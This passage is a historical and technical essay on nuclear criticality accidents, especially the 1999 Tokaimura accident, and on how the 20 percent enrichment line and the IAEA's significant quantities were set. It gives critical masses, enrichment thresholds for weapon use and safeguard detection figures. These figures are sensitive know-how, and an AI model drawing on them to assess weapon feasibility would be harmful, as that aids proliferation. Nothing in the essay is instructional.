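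On 23 July workers clearing a blocked pipe filled several bottles of the same type with solution more than 200 times as concentrated, and labelled them correctly. The next evening an operator mistook one for a bottle of solvent, carried it to the third floor and poured it into the tank. The resulting burst threw about a fifth of the liquid out of the tank, and he died 49 hours later. An hour and a half after the accident the plant superintendent went in and switched off the stirrer. The liquid settled into a more compact shape and went critical again, giving him and a supervisor doses of about 60 and 100 rad. Neither man knew it had gone critical again until investigators tried to explain their doses.

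The control that failed at Wood River was a limit on concentration. Solution within the limit was safe in any tank, but keeping within it depended on an operator picking the right bottle.

### The licensed process at Tokaimura

JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining, made nuclear fuel materials at Tokaimura, about 120 kilometres north-east of Tokyo. It worked mostly with uranium enriched to 5 percent or less. It also processed more highly enriched uranium for special orders, mainly for the experimental reactor Joyo, in a small separate building that ran for about two months a year.

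The Japanese government licensed this building in 1984. According to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999), the licence set a limit of 2.4 kilograms for uranium enriched to between 16 and 20 percent and restricted the shape of a storage column. Workers were to dissolve one batch of uranium oxide powder in nitric acid in a dissolving tank, then pass the solution to the column, where nitrogen gas would mix it. The column was narrow enough to be safe. The precipitation tank, a wider vessel further along, turned the solution back into a solid and was supposed to receive only the controlled amounts that came through the column.

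The 2.4-kilogram batch limit was sound. At the 1999 order's enrichment of 18.8 percent, a batch contains 0.45 kilograms of uranium-235. The American standard's limit for a solution of any shape and concentration is 0.76 kilograms, so one batch would have stayed subcritical even in the precipitation tank. The column's shape gave separate protection if someone miscounted the batches. On paper, the two protections together look much like the double contingency principle.

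### The shortcuts

JCO abandoned the licensed procedure in stages. Workers had departed from it for years before the company wrote a second procedure, in 1996 or 1997 depending on the account. The new procedure had them dissolve the powder in 10-litre stainless steel buckets, which saved about an hour. In a review of the accident, the NRC (2000) found that JCO's manufacturing and quality assurance divisions had approved the new procedure but its safety division had not. JCO also did not send it to the government. Company spokesmen later told the press that the company had expected the regulator to reject it.

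The last step went further than even the unapproved procedure. In September 1999 a crew of three had to prepare 16.8 kilograms of uranium, or seven batches, as a uniform solution. The outlet of the storage column was about 10 centimetres above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the product bottles. The bottles were easier to fill from the precipitation tank, which also had a stirrer that could mix the whole order at once. The crew therefore poured the solution from the buckets into a flask, then through a funnel into the tank.

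Mixing the whole order in one vessel removed both protections. It combined all the batches, which broke the mass limit, and the only convenient vessel did not have a safe shape. The two safeguards were independent in an engineer's sense, because no leak or broken gauge would have defeated both, but the wish to get a uniform product quickly was reason enough to bypass both.

The tank held about 100 litres and was 45 centimetres across, far wider than the American standard allows for a cylinder of uranyl fluoride solution even at 5 percent enrichment.

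### Twenty hours of criticality

The crew poured four batches into the tank on 29 September. It now held four times the batch limit but would have looked and felt normal. They added two more batches the next morning, and at about 10:35, near the end of pouring the seventh, the solution went critical. By then the tank held about 16.6 kilograms of uranium, including 3.1 kilograms of uranium-235, in 45 litres of liquid. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that a pool of that shape needs only about 10 percent more uranium than a sphere to go critical.

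After a first burst, the reaction settled to a fairly steady level, and its power fell by only about half in 17 hours. A jacket of cooling water around the lower part of the tank reflected neutrons back into the solution. Gamma-ray alarms had sounded and everyone had left the building, but the site had no criticality alarm and no neutron detectors of its own. Officials were unsure whether the reaction was still going on until neutron readings that evening showed that it was.

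Computer modelling suggested that draining the jacket might stop the reaction. From 02:35 on 1 October, small teams took turns running to the pipework outside the building, each under a strict dose limit. They opened a drain valve, then broke the pipe, and the power fell by about a factor of four but levelled off again. They then blew argon gas through the pipe to push out the remaining water. The reaction stopped at about 06:30, and workers added boric acid, which absorbs neutrons, to keep it from restarting.

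The worker holding the funnel received a dose of 16 to 20 gray equivalents, a unit that weights neutron doses by how much damage they do compared with gamma rays, and died 82 days later. A dose of about 4 is often fatal without treatment. The worker who was pouring received 6 to 10 and died after 210 days. The third, who was at a desk a few metres away, received 1 to 4.5 and left hospital after almost three months.

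Outside the site the doses were far smaller. The highest estimated dose to a member of the public was 24 millisieverts, or 2.4 rem, and most were below 5 millisieverts. Little radioactive material escaped, and most of the public's dose came from radiation that passed directly from the tank through the walls. At about 3 p.m. the mayor, without waiting for guidance from the national government, recommended that people within 350 metres leave. That night the prefecture advised some 310,000 people within 10 kilometres to stay indoors.

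### What the regulators assumed about people

Japan's licensing reviewers had seen "no possibility" that a malfunction or other failure could cause a criticality accident. Given the equipment and the approved procedure, this was close to true, and no equipment failed on 30 September. The reviewers' mistake was to assume that workers would always follow the procedure. According to the NRC, the regulator's philosophy was that the system was safe if people operated it as approved.

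Because an accident was supposedly impossible, the building needed no criticality alarm and was not covered by the national plan for nuclear disasters. The regulator had not inspected it since 1992. In 1997, after a fire and explosion at a nearby nuclear plant, officials considered inspecting JCO but decided against it because the company had reported no incidents.

The crew had little chance of catching the mistake. JCO had laid off about a third of its staff within the previous year, under pressure from foreign competition. Nobody had made this fuel for about three years, two of the three workers had never run the process, and the third had only a few months' experience. Their usual material was enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, which is safe in amounts several times larger. The NRC thought the workers would probably not have taken the shortcut if they had understood the difference.

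The American rule proposed in June 2026 would waive the alarm requirement only where criticality is physically impossible. JCO's building could not have qualified, because uranium enriched to 18.8 percent readily goes critical in solution. The Japanese reviewers had relied on administrative rules, which the crew could break by pouring solution through a funnel.

### The prosecutions

The government revoked JCO's licence, and on 3 March 2003 the Mito District Court convicted six employees of professional negligence resulting in death. The Japan Times' *Six JCO employees sentenced over fatal '99 nuclear accident* (2003) reported that Kenzo Koshijima, who had run the plant, received three years in prison, suspended for five, and a fine of 500,000 yen. The others received suspended terms of two to three years. They had been managers and field supervisors, according to *Judgement on JCO Criticality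 Accident* in the Japanese anti-nuclear newsletter Nuke Info Tokyo. The company was fined 1 million yen, far less than the $93 million or more it expected to pay local people and businesses.

The defence had argued that the government's inspections were flawed and, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, that the state corporation ordering the fuel had made unreasonable demands. The court rejected the argument about inspections. It may well have been right as to criminal guilt, but the official Japanese investigation had listed the lack of inspections among the causes of the accident.

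The customer's role is harder to judge. Before the verdict, Nuke Info Tokyo complained in *JCO Criticality Accident Three Years On Questions Still Unanswered* that nobody had explained in detail how and why the precipitation tank came into use. The low outlet and the stirrer are a plausible explanation, though McLaughlin and colleagues present them only as the apparent motive.

### How limits came to be broken

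Tokaimura affected an unusually large number of people, but its causes resembled those of earlier accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues found that each of the 22 accidents had several causes, with human error the dominant one. They attributed none of the accidents to a faulty calculation by a criticality specialist or to equipment failure alone.

Unsuitable vessels are the most consistent feature. In 20 of the 21 accidents with liquids, the material had collected in a vessel that nobody had designed to be safe by its shape. Going by the dimensions in the review, the narrowest was about 35 centimetres across. Plants that used such vessels had to control mass or concentration instead, and those controls were only as good as the numbers that reached the operator. These four accidents, three with liquids and one with metal, show how the numbers and instructions went astray:

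| Accident | Limit | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mayak, December 1960 | 400 g of plutonium in a vessel | An engineer altered the log to show 400 g when the vessel held 682 g. |
| Siberian Chemical Combine, January 1963 | 400 g of uranium in a dissolving vessel | A supervisor wrote 18 g per kg instead of 180. The laboratory then gave the result for another vessel, which was also about ten times too low. |
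| Mayak, December 1965 | 300 g of uranium in a dissolving vessel | By telephone, the laboratory gave the result for batch 1826 instead of 1726: 0.32 percent uranium instead of 44. |
| Siberian Chemical Combine, December 1978 | One plutonium ingot in a container | Two operators shared a job meant for one, the second without written instructions, and put four ingots in one container. |

The 1963 case shows how weak a second check can be. The operator asked for a fresh measurement, but its result was also wrong and happened to match the original mistake.

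Procedural drift, the gradual slide away from an approved way of working, explains why sensible people broke limits they knew about. Operators get no warning of a chain reaction, because a tank at half its critical mass behaves just like an empty one. Any shortcut that leaves the tank subcritical therefore looks safe. At Wood River, workers poured about 20 bottles into the wrong tank without trouble before the fatal one. Overloaded machinery often rattles or overheats before it fails, and workers can learn from that, but experience with fissile solutions mostly leads them to think the rule was too cautious.

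Trying to comply with a limit can itself cause an accident. At Mayak on 10 December 1968, a sample suggested that a large tank held about 480 grams of plutonium, against a limit of 400. The shift supervisor tried to bring it back under the limit. A layer of plutonium-rich organic solvent was floating on the watery solution. On his orders, two operators drew the solvent off through rubber hoses into a glass bottle and emptied the bottle into a 60-litre vessel. The vessel went critical on the second pouring, and the operator holding the bottle lost both legs and a hand. The supervisor then tricked a radiation officer into leaving the area, went back in alone and apparently tried to empty the vessel. This caused a larger burst of radiation, and he died about a month later. McLaughlin and colleagues concluded that policies should encourage staff to report such problems rather than punish them.

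### Whether the physics was ever wrong

McLaughlin and colleagues compared 21 of the accidents with measured critical masses. For each accident, they estimated the amount, concentration and shape of the material and converted it to an equivalent sphere. Eighteen agreed credibly with the measurements. In the other three, the reported amount of material seemed slightly too small to go critical. Neutrons reflected from the surroundings would explain two of these, and a poor measurement of the uranium could explain the third. No accident occurred under conditions where the measured critical masses ruled out a chain reaction.

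The causes assigned to the accidents are less certain. McLaughlin and colleagues call the assignment "necessarily subjective", and they were criticality specialists concluding that their own profession's calculations were not at fault. Several cases fit that conclusion badly.

At the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant in October 1978, a leaking valve diluted a chemical meant to keep uranium from building up in a column. About 10 kilograms collected there instead of the usual 1 kilogram. Analysts had foreseen the dilution in a 1974 safety analysis, but they wrongly assumed that an accident would also require the flow of the chemical to stop. They therefore believed that an accident required two changes, as the double contingency principle demands, when one was enough. This error predated the many human failings that also contributed, including a broken alarm and a chart recorder that had been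 out of paper for weeks.

The vessels at Novosibirsk that went critical in 1997 had been designed with a safe shape, as slabs 10 centimetres thick. The design calculations gave a minimum critical mass of more than 100 kilograms of uranium-235, but about 17 kilograms was enough. The calculations may have been correct for the original design. Since then, however, the walls had bulged, making the slabs as much as 13.2 centimetres thick in places, and a crust of uranium had built up inside over many years. The plant had also raised the enrichment from 36 to 90 percent without consulting the regulator.

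Operators at Windscale in Britain kept within their concentration limit and still had an accident in 1970. Each batch of plutonium solution passing through a vessel was too dilute to go critical in any quantity. But a U-shaped trap in the pipework, fitted to prevent contamination, had caught about 40 litres of solvent, which took a little plutonium out of every batch until it held more than 2 kilograms. Similarly, at Mayak in 1957, the operator kept each batch within an 800-gram limit, but 3 kilograms of uranium-235 accumulated in a vessel downstream. He died 12 days after the accident.

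The claim that wrong physics seldom caused accidents therefore holds for the critical masses themselves. But it understates the mistakes of the people who applied them, who sometimes misjudged where the material would go or how the equipment had changed. It also gives too much weight to disobedience. At Windscale, the accident would have happened even if the workers had followed the concentration limit perfectly, because the limit applied to the solution passing through and not to the material it left behind.

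### The record after Tokaimura

The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (October 2020) dates the last reported criticality accident anywhere to 1999 and the last in the United States to 1978. At the 1966 to 1999 rate, three or four accidents would have been expected in the 21 years after 1999. If accidents happen independently and at random, the chance of seeing none would have been between 2 and 3 percent, so the rate has probably fallen again. The society credits its standards, sturdier designs, better hazard assessment and the sharing of lessons between plants. Accident counts per year do not show how much of the fall is due to these measures and how much to any change in the amount of solution that plants handle.

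## The 20 percent enrichment line, 1954 to 1980

The 20 percent enrichment line began as a condition on American exports. Unlike limits in factories, which guard against accidents, it is meant to guard against the deliberate making of weapons. Physicists can check the factory limits against measured critical masses, but few people outside secret laboratories can check the 20 percent line.

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share uranium and reactor technology for peaceful uses, a policy that became known as Atoms for Peace. Brown and Glaser (2016), in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, describe mixed motives for the proposal. The speech was partly propaganda. Eisenhower also believed that giving away enriched uranium would hamper the Soviet weapons programme more than the American one,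 and companies that sold small reactors abroad might later sell power stations. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected in May 1954 that spreading power reactors would increase the material available for weapons.

That August the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, recommended helping other countries build research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes, with exported fuel "of less than weapons grade". Most American research reactors ran on uranium enriched to about 93 percent, so companies could not export copies that used the same fuel. Nobody had defined "less than weapons grade", so it was unclear how much lower the enrichment had to be.

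### Hafstad's memorandum

The job of defining it went to Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran both the weapons programme and civil nuclear research. Hafstad answered with a secret draft later in 1954, the AEC's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, which notes that there had been "no official determination" of which enrichments counted as weapon quality.

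The strictest option was to ban any uranium enriched enough to explode, regardless of how much someone had. Hafstad put the minimum enrichment for an explosion at about 5 percent. Forsberg and colleagues later calculated that the critical mass becomes infinite at 5.4 percent. Los Alamos had advised that uranium enriched to 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon, but it could not say at what higher enrichment a weapon became practical.

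Hafstad therefore proposed two rules. Uranium enriched to 10 percent or less would be acceptable in any amount. Uranium between 10 and 20 percent would be acceptable only if a country's total holding stayed under a cap, which fell as enrichment rose and was about 31 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent. The cap was meant to keep any country from receiving enough for a single weapon. Hafstad conceded that a country holding the full amount might in theory build one, though this would "require the utmost ingenuity".

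Up to 10 percent, then, Hafstad relied on the composition of the uranium, and from 10 to 20 percent on there being too little of it. Twenty percent was the top of the range because of what reactors needed. These are the designs in the memorandum, with the uranium-235 each required:

| Reactor | American version | Export version |
|---|---|---|
| Materials Testing Reactor, 30 megawatts | 4.6 kg at 93 percent | 5.75 kg at 20 percent |
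| "Swimming pool" reactor | 2.4 kg at 93 percent, for 100 kilowatts | 3.0 kg at 20 percent, for 1,000 kilowatts |
| CP-5 heavy-water reactor, 1 megawatt | 1.15 kg at 93 percent | 1.4 kg at 20 percent |
| "Water boiler", 50 kilowatts | 0.89 kg at 88 percent | 0.9 kg at 10 percent |

In the first three, which used solid fuel, lowering the enrichment to 20 percent took 22 to 25 percent more uranium-235. Hafstad thought this would add little to the cost. At 10 percent, most designs might need two or three times as much uranium-235 as at 93 percent. The reactor would also have to run at a higher power to supply the same flow of neutrons, which would make it cost significantly more.

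The water boiler, a small reactor fuelled with dissolved uranium, was an exception because it worked at 10 percent with almost the same amount of uranium-235 as before. The case for allowing 20 percent therefore came from the larger, solid-fuelled reactors. Hafstad thought most of the first batch of exports could probably be kept to 10 percent or less if necessary.

The same table shows a weakness in the cap. At 20 percent enrichment, 5.75 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in about 29 kilograms of uranium, so one core for a reactor like the Materials Testing Reactor would use nearly all of a country's allowance.

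### The loss of the cap

The cap was already easy to miss in the memorandum itself. The recommendations set it out in full, but the summary on the first page includes only the statement that uranium at 20 percent or less "is considered not of weapons quality", so an official who read no further would not have known about the cap.

Hafstad had asked for a first allocation of 100 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for three to perhaps fifty reactors and experimental assemblies. By December 1954 the United States had announced that it would set aside that amount, according to the Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954). The programme soon outgrew this allocation, and in February 1956 the government released 40,000 kilograms of nuclear material for reactors at home and abroad, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's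 *Major Activities in the Atomic Energy Programs*.

Foreign customers also wanted bigger reactors than the very low-power ones Hafstad had expected most of them to accept. American companies sold smaller relatives of the Materials Testing Reactor to Brazil, West Germany, Denmark and other countries. Brown and Glaser estimate that a typical core held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. A country with one such reactor would pass 31 kilograms once it also held fresh and used fuel, and countries such as Germany and Japan were soon planning several reactors. The United States could have kept the cap only by refusing to sell the reactors its own companies were promoting. It quickly abandoned the cap, which was later forgotten.

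### Highly enriched exports, 1958 to 1978

The enrichment limit lasted only a little longer. In March 1958 the AEC authorised exports of uranium enriched up to 90 percent for research and testing reactors. Each core could contain up to 8 kilograms of uranium-235, whereas Hafstad's cap, at 20 percent enrichment, had allowed a whole country about 6 kilograms. The receiving country had to accept comprehensive safeguards.

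The official reason for the change was to help other countries make their reactors more efficient and economical, according to a progress report by the AEC and the State Department that the National Security Council's executive secretary circulated as *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1958). The report offered no new finding about weapons. It said that American manufacturers had had "considerable difficulty" making sound fuel at 20 percent. Hafstad had expected the development work to be minor, and as late as August 1955 the physicist Alvin Weinberg told an international conference that samples of the export fuel had been tested in two American reactors. The AEC had originally settled on 20 percent partly because the fuel looked cheap and practical, and it gave up the limit when the fuel proved to be expensive and impractical.

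Highly enriched uranium (HEU) then became the standard fuel for American-supplied research reactors, and most of the existing ones switched to it. According to Brown and Glaser, HEU exports reached almost 2.7 tonnes in 1967 and a total of nearly 18 tonnes by 1978. In *A Comprehensive Approach to Elimination of Highly-Enriched-Uranium*, von Hippel (2004) counts about 40 countries that received reactors from the United States, the Soviet Union and other nuclear-weapon states. By the mid-1970s most of these reactors ran on HEU, usually of weapon grade.

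Recovering the material was slow. American exports of HEU reactor fuel had reached 26 tonnes by 1992, and the NRC estimated that 17.5 tonnes were still abroad in January 1993, spread across 51 countries. Much of this was in used fuel, which von Hippel notes typically still contains more than half of its original HEU and becomes easier to handle, and so to steal, as its radioactivity fades.

### The exemption inside the United States

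In the United States, the 20 percent line also came to determine which uranium needed guarding. Before 1966 the AEC had no specific security rules for private companies that held nuclear material under licence. It believed they would look after anything so expensive, according to *Improvements Needed in the Program for the Protection of Special Nuclear Material* (1973), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress. In 1966 one company could not account for a substantial quantity of material, and the AEC decided it needed firmer rules.

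That August the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, convened an outside panel to review the agency's safeguards, and in December the AEC produced a study of the strategic importance of different nuclear materials. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, 2024) says this work ultimately led to security rules that exempted uranium enriched below 20 percent, whatever the quantity. Hafstad had wanted to cap how much uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent a foreign government could receive, but the new rules let an American company hold any amount of it without special protection.

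The first security standards took effect in July 1970. The General Accounting Office found that by March 1973, 497 of the 592 organisations authorised to hold fissile material were exempt from the AEC's security requirements. Some had less than 5 kilograms, and others had material whose isotopic mix the AEC did not consider of high strategic importance. The audit gives only the combined total, so it does not show how many were exempt because of low enrichment.

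The reasoning behind the exemption is still classified. Kemp and colleagues offer three likely reasons: uranium between 10 and 20 percent was rare, a single research reactor held too little of it for a practical weapon, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several reactors at once. They also say the AEC took its view from a panel of industry representatives who expected plutonium to fuel future reactors, which would have made this uranium a minor worry. Lumb (1967), however, in *AEC Safeguards Committee Activities*, called the panel "extremely well balanced" in talents and background.

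The point about scarcity is persuasive, whoever is right about the panel. While every holder had only a few kilograms, scarcity made a written cap like Hafstad's unnecessary. But a rule that depends on scarcity should lapse when the material becomes plentiful, and this rule had no provision for that.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the AEC in 1975, kept 20 percent as the lower limit for weapon-usable uranium in its 1979 security rule. According to an NRC paper on the rule, uranium enriched to between 10 and just under 20 percent falls in a middle class, of "moderate" strategic significance, once a site has 10 kilograms of uranium-235 in that form. The accounting rules summarised in the NRC's *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002) have the same step at 10 percent. Under both sets of rules, a larger amount can move uranium below 20 percent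 into a higher class, but no amount can move it into the top one.

### The return of the line, 1978 to 1980

In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada and the United States had helped supply. The test involved no HEU, but it drew attention to everything else Atoms for Peace had spread around the world. In 1978 the United States set up the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme to develop fuel below 20 percent for the foreign reactors it was supplying. It chose that target even though American officials had proposed a 10 percent line for other purposes in 1977. Brown and Glaser found that nobody considered bringing back the cap.

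The Soviet Union began a similar programme in the same year. Most of its reactors abroad had moved to 36 percent enriched fuel by the time the country collapsed, and funding then ran out. This was a large reduction for the reactors that had used 80 percent fuel, but 36 percent fuel is still HEU.

The 20 percent line received its strongest endorsement in 1980 from the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, an IAEA-led study of how to limit the weapons risks of civil nuclear power. It recommended reducing enrichment in research reactors "preferably to 20% or less", a level it called internationally recognised as "a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to use in weapons. This claim, which Brown and Glaser quote without much comment, went well beyond Hafstad, who had trusted 20 percent only in small amounts. Governments did widely recognise the number by then, but their agreement was much stronger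 evidence of a common practice than of an adequate barrier.

Present definitions use the same 20 percent line. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary defines high-enriched uranium (HEU) as uranium enriched to "at least 20 percent", and anything below that is low-enriched uranium (LEU). Uranium at exactly 20 percent therefore counts as HEU, although both Hafstad's limit and the 1980 study's would have allowed it. Fuel designers who want as much uranium-235 as the rules allow usually choose 19.75 percent. The IAEA also classes LEU as material that nobody can make into a nuclear explosive without enriching it further or converting it into another element in a reactor. Brown and Glaser note that this classification is "not entirely consistent" with the 1954 analysis.

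### Converting the reactors

The conversion programme had to solve the problem that manufacturers in the 1950s could not. Its engineers wanted a new fuel that would fit into the old reactors and last as long as the old fuel. In fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, each gram of uranium-235 comes with about four grams of uranium-238. The uranium-238 absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel needs 10 to 15 percent more uranium-235 to compensate. Von Hippel explains that plates of the same size therefore have to hold more than five times as much uranium.

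Fuel could in principle hold much more uranium. The old fuels contained only 0.5 to 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, while uranium metal contains almost 19. Pure metal swells too much in a reactor, so engineers dispersed particles of uranium compounds in aluminium and packed them more tightly in stages. By about 1990 they had reached 4.8 grams per cubic centimetre, enough to convert most of the foreign reactors that the United States supplied. In 2004, French, Russian and American tests of a uranium-molybdenum alloy intended to reach 8 grams all showed the fuel cracking and swelling.

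American law gave operators a reason to use the new fuels. From 1986 the NRC required operators of the reactors it licensed to convert them to LEU if the government paid. In 1992 Congress barred exports of HEU reactor fuel unless the United States was actively developing a suitable LEU fuel and the buyer promised to switch as soon as one existed. By the end of 2003 the American programme had converted 31 reactors, 11 of them in the United States, where conversions had cost between $0.4 million and $1.6 million each.

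### Whether 20 percent was the right number

Physics supports a band of enrichments in which weapons become impractical. The bottom of the band is fairly firm, because below 5 or 6 percent no amount of the metal can go critical. Above that, the critical mass falls continuously as enrichment rises, and where a weapon becomes practical depends on how large and awkward a device someone would accept. The specialists who have given a public opinion put that point closer to 10 percent than to 20, as Los Alamos did in 1954. Carson Mark, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division until 1973, told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10 percent. Kemp and colleagues, writing about newer reactor fuels, would put the limit at 10 to 12 percent. On this evidence, 20 percent is probably above the band, where a weapon is difficult but possible.

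The best argument for 20 percent is that reactor operators could meet it. If Hafstad was right that most designs needed at least twice as much uranium-235 at 10 percent enrichment as at 93, a reactor converted to 10 percent would have had to hold nearly 19 times as much uranium in the same space. Even the most dilute of the old fuels would have needed about 9 grams per cubic centimetre, nearly double what the programme had achieved by 1990. Operators could have built larger cores instead, but that would have weakened the flow of neutrons they had bought the reactors to produce. Many would probably have stayed on weapon-grade fuel. Moving a reactor from 93 percent to just under 20 makes its fuel far harder to turn into a weapon, which is a real gain even if 20 percent is too high as a safety line.

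A round number that everyone accepts is also easy to enforce. An exporter can check the enrichment of a shipment from a sample. Enforcing a national cap requires knowing what the country already holds, including fuel from other suppliers and used fuel in its ponds. If each supplier had chosen its own percentage, buyers could have gone to the most lenient supplier. This happened with HEU after 1992, when Russia, which had no rule like the American one, became an alternative source for the last few western European reactors still using it.

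Kemp and colleagues complain that generations of nuclear professionals have mistaken 20 percent for the technical boundary between uranium that can make a weapon and uranium that cannot. The history of the limit supports their complaint. Hafstad's limit covered both enrichment and quantity, and the limit on quantity made 20 percent tolerable. Without it, a laboratory with 5 kilograms of 19.75 percent uranium and a plant with 5 tonnes both count as safe, although only the laboratory would have met the 1954 conditions.

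Lowering the line to 10 percent is one way to deal with this, but it would push many research reactors back into the legal class that it took decades and millions of dollars to get them out of. Restoring a limit on the quantity of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent would be closer to what Hafstad proposed and would not affect small reactors. The 31-kilogram cap would probably have to change, since a single ordinary research reactor could exceed it.

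## Significant quantities in international inspection, 1967 to 1980

The United States had abandoned Hafstad's cap, but international inspectors still needed figures in kilograms because they had to decide how large a loss of material they should be able to detect.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Countries that joined it without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their civil nuclear material. The agency's model agreement with these countries defines the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, for weapons or for unknown purposes.

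Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, points out that the agreement left the key terms undefined. The IAEA asked the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts, to define them, and the group worked on the definitions for several years. SAGSI concluded it needed four numbers: the quantity that counts as significant, the time within which inspectors should detect its loss, the probability that they will detect it, and the probability that they will raise a false alarm.

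The model agreement did contain a formula for comparing materials in "effective kilograms", which the IAEA explains in its safeguards glossary. A site that normally uses more than one effective kilogram counts as a facility. For plutonium, the figure is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms of uranium count as 81 effective kilograms at 90 percent enrichment and 4 at 20 percent. This figure changes smoothly with enrichment, whereas the significant quantities that SAGSI recommended jump at 20 percent.

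### From the UN report to SAGSI

The kilogram figures used in inspection came from a report on the effects of nuclear weapons and the cost of acquiring them, which U Thant, the UN secretary-general, received in October 1967. Its experts came from 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. One annex estimated what a country would have to spend on a first arsenal. To price a warhead, the experts assumed it contained about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, citing a Swedish study prepared for the report.

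In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA cited the UN report as the source of its "threshold amounts" for one explosive device. These are 8 kilograms of plutonium containing more than 95 percent plutonium-239, 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 90 to 95 percent, and 8 kilograms of uranium-233. They include the material that a manufacturer would unavoidably lose while making the device. The agency acknowledged that the established nuclear powers could manage with less, but set this aside as a special case. The origin of the uranium-233 figure is less clear, because the UN annex had left that material out of its cost estimates.

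SAGSI kept these weights but applied them to a wider range of material. The 8 kilograms now covered nearly all plutonium, whatever its mixture of isotopes. The 25 kilograms now referred only to the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. About 27 kilograms of uranium at 93 percent enrichment contain that much uranium-235, as do 125 kilograms at 20 percent. However, a bare sphere at 20 percent enrichment needs nearly three times as much uranium-235 to go critical as one at 90 percent, according to Forsberg and colleagues. Counting only the uranium-235 therefore makes the limit stricter for the less enriched material.

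SAGSI submitted its values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and judging inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis. According to the booklet, nobody could deduce the values "from physical or technical axioms", and the choice also involved policy. *Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of IAEA Safeguards* (Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough, 1978) described a system of criteria that the agency was still developing to clarify the treaty language. By 1980 the values were in the first edition of the safeguards glossary, and the agency still uses them.

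### The American cable of October 1977

In Washington, an informal interagency group had been working on its own figures to advise Carl Bennett, the American member of SAGSI. *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978) describes how these figures became government policy. The Shea cited here is James Shea of the NRC, not Thomas Shea of the IAEA. The paper was written for the NRC's commissioners and has since been declassified, and the State Department's cable is attached to it.

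The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which supplied most of the numbers, was supposed to have the advice ready for a SAGSI meeting on 28 September 1977 but missed the date. It then circulated a new draft, and on 7 October the NRC's safeguards staff suggested that the government prepare a report to support the figures. The other agencies apparently thought there was no time. Talks with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, were about to start, and officials wanted an American position on record. The State Department sent the cable on 23 October, two days before the talks, without the NRC's clearance. Shea and Smith report that nobody had done a formal study to set the criteria or rigorously checked that they were consistent with each other.

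These are the losses that American officials wanted the IAEA to be able to detect if they occurred within one country in one year:

| Material | Amount | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 95 to 99 percent |
| Uranium with 10 percent or more of fissile isotopes | 25 kg of uranium-235, or 8 kg of uranium-233 | 95 to 99 percent |
| Uranium with less than 10 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 90 percent |
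| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 90 percent |

The target false alarm rate was 1 to 5 percent. Under a rule for mixtures, 4 kilograms of uranium-233 and 12.5 kilograms of uranium-235 together counted as one significant quantity.

The figures are less precise than they appear. Officials wrote that 100 kilograms would be as acceptable as 75 for the less enriched uranium. They preferred to divide uranium at 10 percent enrichment but would also accept 20, and the only reason they gave for preferring 10 was that the IAEA had practical problems making distinctions at 20. They opposed a separate middle category starting at 10 percent, which would have resembled Hafstad's scheme of 1954. If the IAEA had adopted the 10 percent line, the significant quantity for uranium between 10 and 20 percent would now be 25 kilograms of uranium-235 instead of 75.

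The cable's figures match the IAEA's, but this does not prove that Washington dictated them, because the advice had missed the September meeting and the 8 and 25 kilograms had been in print since 1967. The 75 kilograms are harder to account for. The figure is three times 25 and also roughly the amount of uranium-235 in 10 tonnes of natural uranium, but neither the cable nor the IAEA's booklet gives a derivation.

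### The NRC staff's objections

The NRC's staff thought fixed quantities could help the IAEA decide how often to inspect a plant and which countries to report to its Board of Governors, the committee of member states that oversees the agency. But the staff doubted that these benefits outweighed the risks. Governments might conclude that smaller thefts did not matter, or that a plant with less than the stated amount needed no safeguards. The staff also worried about repeated small diversions, and did not want anyone to treat the goal as a tolerable loss.

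The NRC staff also thought some of the goals were out of reach. State Department officials had written that goals should not be lowered to match what inspectors could currently do, because the shortfall would show how much more money and research the IAEA needed. The NRC staff agreed that goals could be ambitious, but wanted there to be some conceivable way to meet them within a reasonable time. They doubted that inspectors could meet the plutonium goal in any country with a plant reprocessing 100 tonnes or more of used fuel a year. (Reprocessing is the chemical extraction of plutonium and uranium from used fuel.) They said some combinations of detection and false-alarm rates might be "virtually impossible" to achieve, and asked for an analysis of the measurements each would require.

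They wanted the United States to advocate an enrichment line of 20 percent instead of 10, as in its domestic rules, unless someone gave a reason not to. The IAEA settled on 20 percent.

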